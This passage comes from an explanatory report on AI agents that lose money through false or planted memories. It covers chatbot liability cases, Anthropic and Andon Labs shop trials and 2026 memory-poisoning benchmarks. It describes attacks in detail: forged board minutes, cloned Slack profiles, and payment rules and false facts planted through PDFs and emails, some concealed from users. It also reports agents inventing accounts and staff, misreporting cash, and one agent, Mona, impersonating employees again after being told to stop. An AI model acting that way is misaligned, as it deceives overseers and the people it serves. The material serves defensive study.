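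Sharing the rule with only some agents could produce more disputes. If the chatbot and an AI telephone agent used the same memory but human staff still decided refunds, a cautious customer could call to confirm the 90-day rule and hear it repeated, and staff would still refuse the refund. The airline would then find it very difficult to argue that the customer should have checked more carefully.

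Cursor's bot described a restriction but did not enforce it. An account-management agent that read "one device per subscription" in shared memory could have started suspending customers who used two computers. Truell's Reddit post would not have stopped the agent, because the entry would still have been in memory.

### Authority to change the terms

A business's best defence here is that its published terms govern the sale and that it never gave the chatbot power to change them. The Hangzhou court accepted a similar argument about the promise of compensation. Mondaq's legal analysis of chatbot errors also says that lack of authority can matter a great deal in disputes over whether a statement changed an existing obligation.

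But the customer may not need to show that the terms changed. Mondaq notes that a statement can mislead without changing them. Moffatt won this way, by proving a careless false statement and a loss.

The two routes can lead to different payouts. In Moffatt's case the amounts are probably the same, since a correct answer would have let Moffatt request the $380 fare before flying. They could differ for the customer with opened headphones in the refund example. If she had already bought them when the agent promised her $60, she lost no money just by believing the promise. A claim for misrepresentation might recover only what she spent because of the promise, such as postage. To get the full $60, she would probably need to show that the promise bound the retailer.

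She has a better chance of showing this if the agent can issue refunds. A company that connects a model to its payment system and lets it approve refunds up to $200 has given it some real power to decide. Even if an internal rule limited that power, she could argue apparent authority, meaning that the company made the agent look authorised to people who could not have known about the rule.

### Reasonable reliance

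Air Canada's argument about the link was reasonable to try, because the correct policy was one click away. Businesses can strengthen this argument by warning customers that automated answers may contain errors. Mondaq argues that a warning is only one of several relevant facts. The warning carries less weight if the company puts the chatbot inside its official app, gives it access to the customer's account, lets it answer without qualification and makes a human hard to reach. Customers have much less reason to rely on a chatbot that gives office hours on a public page than on one that greets a logged-in customer by name and states her payment deadline. Sam's reply was also easier to trust because it came from a support address under a human name.

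The defence works best when the answer is absurd. Few people could reasonably believe that an $18,000 charter flight was free, and anyone who planted that price in the agent's memory knew it was false. A 90-day refund window sounds normal, so a customer has little reason to question it. Reliance is harder to assess when a customer's own shopping agent makes the purchase, because it may accept a price that a person would find suspicious.

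To claim a financial loss, the customer must also have acted on the answer, for example by buying a second subscription for her laptop after reading Sam's message, and not just have been annoyed by it.

### Misleading conduct

Consumer law can make a business responsible for a misleading statement even if the business took care. Inside Retail reports that a chatbot can fall under Australian Consumer Law's ban on misleading or deceptive conduct by promising too generous a refund or by wrongly telling shoppers they have no remedy. It also reports that Australia's competition regulator warned in 2025 that misleading AI answers could expose companies to enforcement action and significant penalties.

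The company's best defence is that the statement, read in context, would not have misled an ordinary customer. A clear correction in the same conversation, before the customer pays, would help this defence more than a correct policy elsewhere on the website, for the reason Rivers gave. Good intentions are not a defence, because the Australian ban does not depend on intent, but they may affect the penalty.

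A regulator can also consider the effect of errors across all customers. Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, had to adjust its shopping assistant after the assistant talked about its "mother", and later testing found that it gave unclear or wrong answers about basic prices. No single shopper would be likely to sue over a 50-cent error, but Inside Retail points out that small pricing errors still create legal risk when a chatbot repeats them to many customers.

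### Correcting the error and finding other customers

Moffatt v. Air Canada offers the least guidance on whether a business must look for other customers who received the same wrong answer. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt, but not to fix the chatbot or look for other affected passengers, and Moffatt had not asked for that. A business can argue that it has no general duty to search for people who have not complained, and that one bad answer doesn't prove there were others.

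Mondaq says that, depending on the circumstances, a company may have to investigate an error, work out whether it affected other users and put right the harm. After Air Canada's representative admitted the problem in February 2023, a passenger who got the same answer in March would have found it much easier to prove negligence, because the airline already knew about the error. A company would also find it harder to claim that an error was isolated if it came from a false entry in shared memory.

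A customer's message can trigger a bank's legal duties. Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, a bank must follow a set procedure once it receives a qualifying notice of an error, which can be oral. The bank may ask for written confirmation within 10 business days, but the procedure starts with the original notice. If a customer types "that transfer was not mine" and the chatbot replies without passing the message on, the bank may miss a legal deadline even if the chatbot said nothing false. Whether a chat message counts as notice depends on its content, the channel and what the bank has told its customers. Regulation Z, which covers credit billing errors, generally requires written notice to a designated address within 60 days of the first statement containing the error. A bank could argue that a chat message doesn't qualify, but that argument is less attractive if its chatbot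 told the customer that it had opened a dispute.

A company needs logs to find affected customers, as the retailer with the false refund rule did. Barnes Law recommends keeping prompts, outputs, model versions and details of any human review, which can also serve as evidence in a dispute. Cursor could correct its invented rule publicly because the user had posted the email, but a customer who had privately received the same answer might never see a correction on Reddit.

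### Recovering the money from a supplier or insurer

A business that compensates its customers may try to recover the cost from the AI system's supplier. Barnes Law advises suppliers not to promise error-free output and notes that they may cap their liability based on the fees paid. Under such a cap, a retailer that paid $10,000 for a chatbot and lost $72,000 to a false refund rule might recover no more than $10,000. English law restricts some of these clauses, and a clause excluding all losses from AI output may protect the supplier less than it expects.

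Insurance is another possibility. PYMNTS reports that in May 2025 Lloyd's of London launched cover, through a startup called Armilla, for court claims by customers or third parties harmed by an underperforming AI product. That description fits a claim like Moffatt's, but the policy may not cover a retailer whose agents have paid 1,200 refunds it did not owe, since none of those customers would sue.

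## An AI agent running a shop on invented payment details and forged documents

Air Canada's chatbot and Cursor's support bot misinformed customers about company policies, but people still decided what to do with the money. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by giving them real businesses, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Later that year, Wall Street Journal reporters spent three weeks trying to trick the agent at a similar shop in their newsroom.

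The agents lost money in many ways, only some of which involved false facts, such as invented payment details and forged policies. Others were poor decisions, like giving away an item despite knowing what it cost.

### The first shop

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* described a trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius and told it to make a profit, warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The published instructions show a placeholder instead of the starting balance.

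Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could also email wholesalers and ask Andon Labs by email to restock the shop. Andon Labs played the wholesalers too, without telling Claudius. For memory, Claudius kept notes, such as the shop's balance and projected cash flow.

| What Claudius did | Kind of error |
|---|---|
| Told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up | Invented fact |
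| Quoted prices for metal cubes without research, some of them below cost | Poor decision |
| Gave out discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube | Poor decision |
| Passed up $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a soft drink that sells online for $15 | Poor decision |
| Kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero beside a fridge where it was free | Poor decision |
| Recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place | Invented fact, saved in notes |

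Of Claudius's errors, the made-up account on Venmo, a payment app, best fits this subject. A customer who followed the instructions could have paid the full price without the shop receiving anything. Anthropic says that Claudius gave out the false details "for a time", but doesn't say how many customers used them or whether any money went missing. The details could have come from the agent's notes or from earlier messages still in its context window, so it is unclear whether this was a false stored fact.

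The shop's net value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. If Claudius had quoted a price without research and then saved that guess as the cost of a cube, its memory would have held a false price, but Anthropic describes only the careless quoting. Anthropic says the shop did not make money and charts its net value, but does not state a final balance.

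The discounts point to a different memory problem, in which the agent made a sensible decision but didn't keep to it. This can cost a shop as much as storing a false rule. Claudius offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who were almost its only customers. When one of them questioned this, the agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

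The imaginary meeting was part of an episode that began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering products. It then worked out that it was April Fool's Day, and its notes described the meeting, in which Anthropic's security team supposedly explained that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as a joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to normal.

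That note is the clearest example of a false stored fact in the first trial. The agent made up an event, wrote it down and repeated it to other people. This doesn't seem to have cost anything, and it may even have helped Claudius recover. But an agent that can record an imaginary meeting with security could also record an imaginary meeting in which a wholesaler agreed to halve its prices, and then set the shop's prices based on that.

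### Better tools and a supervising agent

Anthropic reported on the second phase in December, in a follow-up also titled *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Its inventory system always showed what the agent had paid for each item, so it no longer had to remember or guess. It also got a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. A human still had to handle purchases because Anthropic gave the agent no access to a payment interface.

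Anthropic also required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Claudius's prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but both became more realistic. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, even as the business added a second machine in San Francisco and opened in New York and London. Anthropic charts the margins but does not give a total profit.

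The improvement is hard to credit to any one change because Anthropic made several and kept adjusting the system. Anthropic considers the procedures among the most effective changes. But employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which would have raised margins even if the agent had stayed the same.

The supervising agent probably helped least. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash turned down more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash's supervision.

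Anthropic thinks Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both used the same underlying model. For example, when an engineer asked to lock in a price for a large purchase of onions in January, Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. Neither agent noticed that US law has banned such contracts since 1958, and Cash cancelled the plan only after another employee told them. The mistake came from ignorance of the law, but it's useful evidence about supervision because the second agent missed the same thing as the first.

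A supervisor can also introduce false figures. In one message to Claudius, the agent it supervised, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The gap should have been $12,350.80, so the reported figure was $63.55 too low, unless Cash took the two figures at different times. The error is trivial, but an agent that copied such figures into its notes would have a false financial record from a source that seemed authoritative.

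Claudius also accepted a false claim about who was in charge. During a vote on the new chief executive's name, one employee said their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed this without evidence. The employee then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague, and Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive. The people running the project had to put Cash back in charge. Nobody reported a financial loss, but Cash's rules would have given Mihir the final say over the shop's money.

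### Forged board papers at the Wall Street Journal

The newsroom trial began after Wall Street Journal columnist Joanna Stern agreed in mid-November 2025 to host a machine. Her article, republished by To Vima, describes two versions of Claudius. The first used Sonnet 3.7 and followed its rules fairly strictly until Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists.

One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages convincing Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then announced a free-for-all, meant to last a day, and gave away stock. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity and had to stop charging for goods. The rule was fake, but Claudius set every price to zero.

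During the same period, the agent also agreed to buy several bottles of wine, a live fish and a PlayStation 5, all of which it gave away. The business was by then more than $1,000 in the red. The forged rule cannot account for the whole loss, because buying a games console for "marketing purposes" was a poor decision in itself. The AI Incident Database lists the Journal's article under a headline that gives the loss as "hundreds of dollars". The return of the PlayStation may explain the difference. Claudius also falsely told one journalist that it had left cash for her beside the machine, and Stern found her searching for it.

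After a week, Anthropic and Andon Labs installed the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Cash ended the free offer, and for a while Claudius rejected requests for lower prices. Long then gave Claudius a PDF stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. She also gave it fake board minutes. According to these documents, the board had suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and temporarily stopped all for-profit sales.

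Claudius told Cash the news, and Cash accepted it after they discussed it. Everything became free again. Stern does not give a separate figure for the cost of this second giveaway.

The forgery worked partly because it targeted the supervisor's authority. Once Cash accepted the papers, it could no longer refuse requests for free goods. Cash also had no independent source, like the reviewing agent in the charter-flight example. It received the papers through the agent it was supposed to supervise, then discussed them with that agent. Stern describes no check with Andon Labs, which had set up the business and could have exposed the forgery in one message.

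The value of a second agent depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. For a forged document to succeed, both must accept it:

P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts | first accepts)

Suppose two agents each accept one forgery in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in 25. If the second agent accepts every forgery that the first does, one in five still succeeds and the second agent adds no protection. These rates are hypothetical, and we can't estimate the real ones from a single successful forgery at the Journal. A second agent running on a different model might make different mistakes, but it would still need a way to check the documents with someone other than Claudius.

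### How long the false authority lasted

Neither Stern nor Anthropic says whether the agents saved the forged board decision in their notes. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have failed because its context window filled up with instructions and conversations, making it easier to lose track of goals and rules. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder, later told Fortune (2026) that the AI handles a single task very well but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once. These explanations suggest that the false authority persisted in the conversation. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team responsible for the project, said another reason for the failure was that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions Claude's users get.

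Barry's fake rule also had effects outside the conversation. Claudius had changed the prices on the machine, so a customer who had never heard of the rule could also take a free drink. Clearing the agent's memory would not have restored the prices. As with the free charter flight, checking charges against the machine's price list would have been circular, because Claudius had already changed the list. Cash was able to end the offer, which suggests that the false rule itself had little influence on the second version, although that version also used a newer model.

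### A cloned employee and $50,000 of credit

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by AI agents at AI companies and similar businesses. The machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods in total, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from Andon Labs' staff. Some of the report's examples use the same shop name as Anthropic's Project Vend, so the two may describe some of the same incidents.

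In the closest parallel to the forged board papers, customers copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile. The agent could see only each user's name, so it could not tell the real employee from the impostors, who persuaded it to agree to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The shop lost nothing, because a person had to complete every purchase and no order went through.

The largest sum in the report came from the agent's own offer to sell $50 of store credit for $1 during a "Happy Hour". A customer whom the report calls Ben asked for a thousand of these credits, and the agent agreed to give him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. After another $13 of orders, he had $48,987 left. Andon Labs describes this as a direct loss of $49,000, but the shop would have lost that much only if Ben had spent the credit on goods that cost the shop $49,000.

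The agent made a poor offer and then seems to have recorded the payment falsely. When it warned Andon Labs that the shop might go bankrupt, it listed Ben's $1,000 as a "major cash injection". If he had paid entirely in credit, the shop had received no cash, and anyone using the agent's summary to decide whether the shop could afford its next order would have overestimated its cash by $1,000. In the same message, the agent put the cost of the Happy Hour orders at about $493,345, against revenue of $40. It eventually cancelled the orders.

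Another agent invented a price review process. When Andon Labs' Lukas asked who made sure prices were fair, the agent said that at least two people on a pricing and finance team reviewed each change. No such team existed, and when asked for names, the agent made up four. This cost the shop nothing directly, but another agent that read the claim could have treated the price as already approved by people and skipped its own check.

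Andon Labs also used separate AI agents to look for misconduct. To save money, it showed them only short stretches of the conversation, and it admits that they often could not verify whether a shop agent was telling the truth. They could notice obviously harmful behaviour, but their weakness, unlike Cash's, was that a plausible false price would look normal to them without the records needed to check it.

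### Larger shops in 2026

Andon Labs then moved on to ordinary premises, giving an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 10 April 2026, and The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) soon reported that it was "limping along". Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how Luna handled hiring, stock, prices and suppliers.

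Luna ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the shop's bathroom, then mistook them for merchandise and listed them for sale, according to SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026). Luna lost track of what the covers were for, much as the blender refund rule lost its conditions when software condensed it, though SFist does not say whether Luna's memory caused the mix-up. SFist also speculates that Luna may have been making up prices.

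The shop's finances do not show what these errors cost. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* put Luna's spending at about $13,000 in the month the shop opened, but that figure does not measure losses. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an August entry in an incident monitor, reports significant losses but gives no amount. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so it is weak evidence.

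At a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, an agent called Mona took in about $4,700 in its first two weeks and ordered 6,000 napkins that nobody had asked for (Nextgov, 2026). *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on two more purchases, 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. These orders count as poor decisions because the reports describe no invented record or forged instruction behind them, though Mona may have wrongly assumed that the kitchen could cook eggs.

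Mona deceived people about its own authority. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona posed as an Andon Labs employee in emails to the alcohol licensing department, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. After being told to stop, it did so again under another employee's name.

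## Payment rules and financial advice planted through emails and documents

Wall Street Journal reporters gave Claudius forged documents, and it acted on them in the same conversation. A document or email can also affect an agent weeks later if the agent saves information from it to memory and nobody reviews the entry. In 2026, several research groups used test agents and simulated users to measure how often this happens.

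### A temporary payment procedure becomes permanent

*MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example involving a new supplier. On 30 May, a user asks an agent to review the supplier's onboarding PDF. An attacker has put a payment instruction in the file, marked as valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details as a supplier preference but leaves out the expiry date. On 13 July, it retrieves the preference while processing an invoice and sends the money to an obsolete account.

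The date disappears in much the same way as the expiry of the blender refund rule. The attacker doesn't need to hide it, so a person who reads the PDF in May may see nothing suspicious. The loss depends on who controls the obsolete account, which Chen and colleagues don't specify. If the account has closed, the bank may return the payment, and the supplier gets its money late. If the attacker controls the account, the money is probably gone and the supplier will still expect payment.

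The business has almost two weeks between the expiry and the invoice to fix the memory. In the good outcome, the user asks the agent on 1 July to remove the stale rule, and the agent does so while keeping the supplier's valid preferences. The same request on 14 July would correct the memory but not recover the payment.

Besides the illustrative supplier example, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 310 cases that follow a similar course. In each case, an agent takes in harmful content during one task and later gets an ordinary task that doesn't mention memory. The researchers counted harm only if a test server recorded it, so a plan or an unsent draft did not count. They ran every case on 24 configurations, which combined two open-source agents (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three language models. The table shows their average results beside the matching steps of the supplier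 example.

| Stage | In the supplier example | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent saves something | A supplier preference | 91.1% of cases |
| Memory contains the harmful content | Payment details without the date | 84.2% of cases |
| Later task retrieves it | Invoice arrives on 13 July | 76.1% of cases |
| Agent follows it | Agent chooses the old account | 53.7% of cases |
| Server records the harm | Payment goes out | 50.3% of cases |
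| Agent removes the harmful content | Old account details deleted | 86.3% of stored cases |
| Agent also keeps all valid entries | Other preferences remain | 56.1% of stored cases |

Attacks fail most often after the agent has retrieved the harmful content, when it ignores or rejects that content in roughly three cases out of ten. Once it follows the content, the harm nearly always occurs. An agent that reads a stored payment rule therefore has a fair chance of noticing a problem, but the surrounding software rarely stops it if it follows the rule.

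The average covers results from 33.9% to 64.5%, depending on the configuration. It is not specific to payments, because the researchers classify harm under headings such as data leakage and unauthorised action, with no separate category for financial loss. In one case, an attacker plants a rule about sharing information from a smart home, and the agent later sends details of locks and cameras to an after-sales group without asking the owner.

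The storage rate may be higher than a business would see with incoming documents, because in 135 of the 310 cases the harmful content arrives in a user's message, which an agent has more reason to trust than a PDF. In one case that Chen and colleagues publish in detail, the user tells the agent to save a harmful exception from a handoff document to long-term memory. Such a case shows what happens after someone saves a bad rule, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent would have saved the rule unprompted.

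The researchers ran each case once per configuration and used another language model to judge most of the stages. Its judgments matched those of two human annotators in about 91% of a sample of 500. This seems good enough to support the broad pattern, but not a difference of one or two points between memory systems.

### Deleting one rule and keeping the rest

The repair results are probably the most useful part of the benchmark for a business. Agents removed the harmful content in 86.3% of the cases where they had stored it, but often deleted valid entries too. They removed it and kept every required valid entry in only 56.1% of those cases.

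Suppose the supplier's other preferences include a 2% discount for paying within ten days. If the agent deletes that entry along with the obsolete account, the business loses €160 on an €8,000 invoice. This is much less than losing €8,000 to a fraudster, but the business may not notice the loss because the repair appears to have worked.

The benchmark's repair task is harder than the one in the supplier example, where the user knows which rule is stale and asks the agent to remove it. In the benchmark, the agent gets a general request to check its memory against the official files and correct anything unsafe, so it has to find the bad rule itself.

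Success rates varied far more for repairs than for the attacks. With an add-on memory system called A-MEM, OpenClaw running GPT-5.5 repaired 93.3% of its poisoned memories, while Hermes running DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired 21.2%. A business therefore can't tell from the memory product alone whether it could clean up after a false payment rule. It would have to test the agent, model and memory system together, and include some valid supplier entries in the test.

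### One email and a later question about money

In Chen and colleagues' supplier example, the user asks the agent to read the document. An agent that monitors an inbox may read a harmful email without being asked. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether their attack, MemGhost, could use a single email to make a personal agent save something false, not mention it, and act on it in a later session.

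The attacker in these tests can't see the agent's reply or try again with a better email, so the researchers trained a small language model to write the emails, using an imitation agent for practice instead of the real targets. Simple handwritten attacks never worked against the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the trained attacker succeeded against both. Testing with only simple emails would have made these models look safer than they were.

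Financial loss is one of five kinds of harm in the benchmark. In a hypothetical example, an email leads the agent to record that a customer's savings account has no withdrawal penalty. Weeks later, she asks where to keep €20,000 that she will need in the spring, and the agent recommends that account. If the real penalty is 3%, she loses €600 when she withdraws the money. She has no reason to connect the recommendation with an email she may never have opened.

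Zhang and colleagues found that the models sometimes refused to apply planted advice about cybersecurity. In the other four categories, including financial loss, the gap between storing and applying false memories was small, probably because a recommendation to use a particular savings account looks like ordinary advice. Safety training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests won't help much if the request is harmless and the stored fact is wrong.

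The headline success rate of 87.5% (49 of 56 test cases) comes from OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 in background mode, in which the agent checks the inbox on a schedule while the user is away. The cases cover all five kinds of harm, so the rate doesn't measure financial advice alone. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 76% to 94%.

The selection of cases also raises the success rate. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 candidate false memories and put each directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. They kept the 108 that changed its behaviour as intended, using 52 for training and 56 for testing. This selection is reasonable for studying whether an email can deliver a harmful memory, but it removes memories that this agent would have ignored. If all 92 rejected candidates had counted as failures, the success rate would have been around 47%.

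Success fell to 75.0% when a user asked the agent to check the inbox and read its reply. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a different agent, success was 71.4% when the agent ran in the background and 48.2% when the user was present. The rates differ partly because a background agent may not send the user any message, which makes concealment easy.

Attack success fell most when the user asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the attack then succeeded in only one of 56 cases (1.8%). The request helped because the study counts only concealed attacks as successes, and the replies usually revealed that something had happened. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and the memory affected later behaviour in 48.2%. A user who skimmed the reply and did nothing could therefore still get bad advice later.

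With the same request, the attack still succeeded 23.2% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6. A business could add a similar request to the agent's scheduled tasks, but someone would have to read the reports, and Zhang and colleagues tested the request only with a user present.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, describe an email attack closer to payment fraud. The attacker sends an email giving a false new address for a colleague, and the agent stores it. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, the agent sends the message to the attacker. An attacker could plant false bank details for a supplier in much the same way, so that the agent later pays an invoice into the attacker's account. Torres and colleagues report that, across five agents and four language models, agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time, with an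 average activation rate of about 60%.

### Agents that save and recall more readily

Dash and colleagues, who identified the four routes into memory described earlier, also measured attacks through each of them. Their benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 attack cases. They ran the agents OpenClaw and Hermes on the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked what each agent stored and whether that content influenced a later session. The table's percentages for later effect include only cases in which the agent had stored the content.

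| Route into memory | Planted content | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later effect | Hermes: stored | Hermes: later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to remember | Direct instruction | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Request to remember | Conditional instruction | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Policy of saving relevant facts | False fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Policy of saving relevant facts | False record of a past task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
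| Summary of a session | Repeated claim | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Reusable procedure | Harmful step | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

A wrong bank account for a supplier, stated in a document, would count as a false fact. OpenClaw rarely stored false facts, while Hermes stored almost two-thirds of them. Filters that look for hostile instructions are likely to miss this kind of text because it contains no instructions.

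The result for repeated claims suggests how a false price, such as OWASP's free charter flights, could enter memory through repetition. According to Dash and colleagues, a model summarising a long session treats repetition as a sign of importance. Their attacks repeated claims in material that the agent read, while OWASP's attacker repeats a price to the agent. A summary could treat both the same way.

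Dash and colleagues conclude that agents that write and retrieve memory more readily are easier to exploit. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save and loads its stored memory into the context window at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the model runs a search. The overall attack success rate is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes, calculated by multiplying the storage rate by the later-effect rate for each row and then averaging the rows.

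The explanation is plausible. An agent that recalls every supplier preference without prompting is more convenient for a business, but it will recall a false one just as reliably. The evidence for the general claim is weaker, because two agents differ in many ways besides their memory settings, and Dash and colleagues used only one language model.

Other results don't show the same gap. Chen and colleagues tested the agents with their built-in memory and averaged the results over three models. OpenClaw stored harmful content in 83.1% of cases and Hermes in 77.9%, while the full attack succeeded in 52.5% of cases on OpenClaw and 53.1% on Hermes. In background mode, Zhang and colleagues' emails succeeded slightly more often against OpenClaw (87.5%) than against Hermes (82.1%).

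One possible reason is that a strong attack, or a user who asks the agent to save something, cancels out the benefit of a cautious saving policy. That would fit Chen and colleagues' handoff case, where the agent did not have to judge whether the exception was worth keeping. The software versions and models also differed. Saving less by default still looks sensible, but that alone is unlikely to stop a well-written email.

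MPBench also simplifies email delivery. The agent receives the contents of emails as labelled text, with an instruction to treat the text as untrusted, rather than fetching the emails through an email tool. This might make the agent more careful than it would be with a real inbox.

### How often a planted instruction returns

A false payment rule could affect one invoice or hundreds. *MEMORYDOJO* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured this by planting an instruction once and then giving the agent a series of ordinary tasks. The researchers created 155 such series of up to 60 tasks each and tested five memory systems. The tasks cover office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. In the banking tests, the planted instruction is meant to make the agent transfer $10 to a particular account.

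With a basic attack and GPT-5.6-Luna as the model, the agent carried out the planted objective in 7.8% to 21.0% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. These figures come from series of tasks that stayed within one area, such as banking. Adapting the attacks to each memory system raised the range to 9.3% to 46.3%. None of these percentages is the rate of unauthorised $10 transfers, because the researchers chart the banking results separately.

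Graphiti, a memory system that organises information as a network of facts, stored at least part of the planted instruction in 98.4% of the basic attacks but retrieved it in only 33.4% of later tasks. In one banking run, Graphiti had kept the full text, but its search returned shorter facts that left the instruction out. That omission happened to protect the account, whereas a similar loss of information in a summary removed the expiry date from the supplier's payment procedure.

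An agent could also make the problem worse by saving a record of its actions. Yang and colleagues distinguish the original planted entry from copies that appear in later sessions. With A-MEM and the adapted attack, about 63% of the sessions that retrieved the instruction included at least one later copy. Deleting the original entry would leave those copies in place, as with the saved notes in the OWASP refund example.

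The delay makes a one-day test misleading. In the adapted attacks on A-MEM, 19.4% of runs had the agent carry out the objective during the task in which it first read the instruction, and 71.0% had it do so in at least one later task. Some of the difference arises because the later tasks gave the attack more chances, but a company that tested its agent with a harmful document and checked for bad payments only that day would still have missed most of the runs in which the attack succeeded.

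The attacks became much weaker when the agent already had a long history. Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 earlier conversations into memory before a series of mixed tasks. The share of later tasks affected fell to 5.3% or less for every memory system, and to zero for Letta. Letta retrieved the planted instruction in 55.7% of later tasks without the history and 7.9% with it.

A low rate per task can still affect many agents. Memora, another of the five systems, had the highest rate in the tests with a long history. Its agent acted on the instruction in only 5.3% of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 56 of 124 runs. One mistake may not matter much for a $10 transfer, but it would be enough to cause serious harm if it affected a supplier's €200,000 invoice. The same applies to planted memories in crypto-wallet agents, whose payments are much harder to reverse.

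Zhang and colleagues started their agents from a clean workspace, so some of their rates might be lower for an agent with a year of supplier records. But those records offer less protection if the agent saves the false rule in a file that it loads at the start of every session, because it then reads the rule whether or not a search would have retrieved it.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

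As the table shows, the figures measure different things, so ranking them would not establish that MemGhost is the most dangerous attack or that one memory system is the safest.

| Study and setup | Content stored | Later effect | What the later figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 24 configurations | 84.2% | 50.3% | All cases, where a server recorded the harm |
| Zhang and colleagues, OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 in the background | 96.4% | 87.5% | All cases, where the agent also concealed the change |
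| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw | 34.3% | 17.4% | Only cases in which the agent stored the content |
| Dash and colleagues, Hermes | 66.7% | 64.7% | Only cases in which the agent stored the content |
| Yang and colleagues, basic attack on five memory systems | 60.8–98.9% | 7.8–21.0% | All later tasks |

The same results can correctly be reported as very different percentages. Suppose an attacker tries 100 agents, and 80 of them store a false payment rule. All 100 agents then perform 20 tasks each, and 40 of the 80 that stored the rule make one wrong payment each. The attack succeeded in 40% of all attempts and 50% of the attempts that stored the rule, but only 2% of the 2,000 later tasks led to a wrong payment.

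The attacks also differ in strength, and the researchers chose their cases in different ways. Changing only the model can greatly change the results. Yang and colleagues found that, with Letta and the same adapted attacks, GPT-5.6-Luna carried out the objective in 46.3% of later tasks, compared with 4.9% for GPT-5.4-mini. Comparisons within a single study, such as Zhang and colleagues' results with and without a request to report what the agent had done, are more reliable.

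None of the studies estimates how often a business will face such an attack. A rough formula for the expected loss over a year is:

expected loss = attempts that reach the agent × share that cause a wrong payment × average loss

The benchmarks provide evidence about the second factor, the success rate, and only for the agents and attacks that the researchers tested. Zhang and colleagues, for example, start with the harmful email already in the inbox and don't model spam filters. If a company's agent receives two such emails a year, 10% of them cause a wrong payment and the average loss is €8,000, the expected annual loss is €1,600. With 200 emails and the same success rate and average loss, it is €160,000.

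### Attempts by companies outside the laboratory

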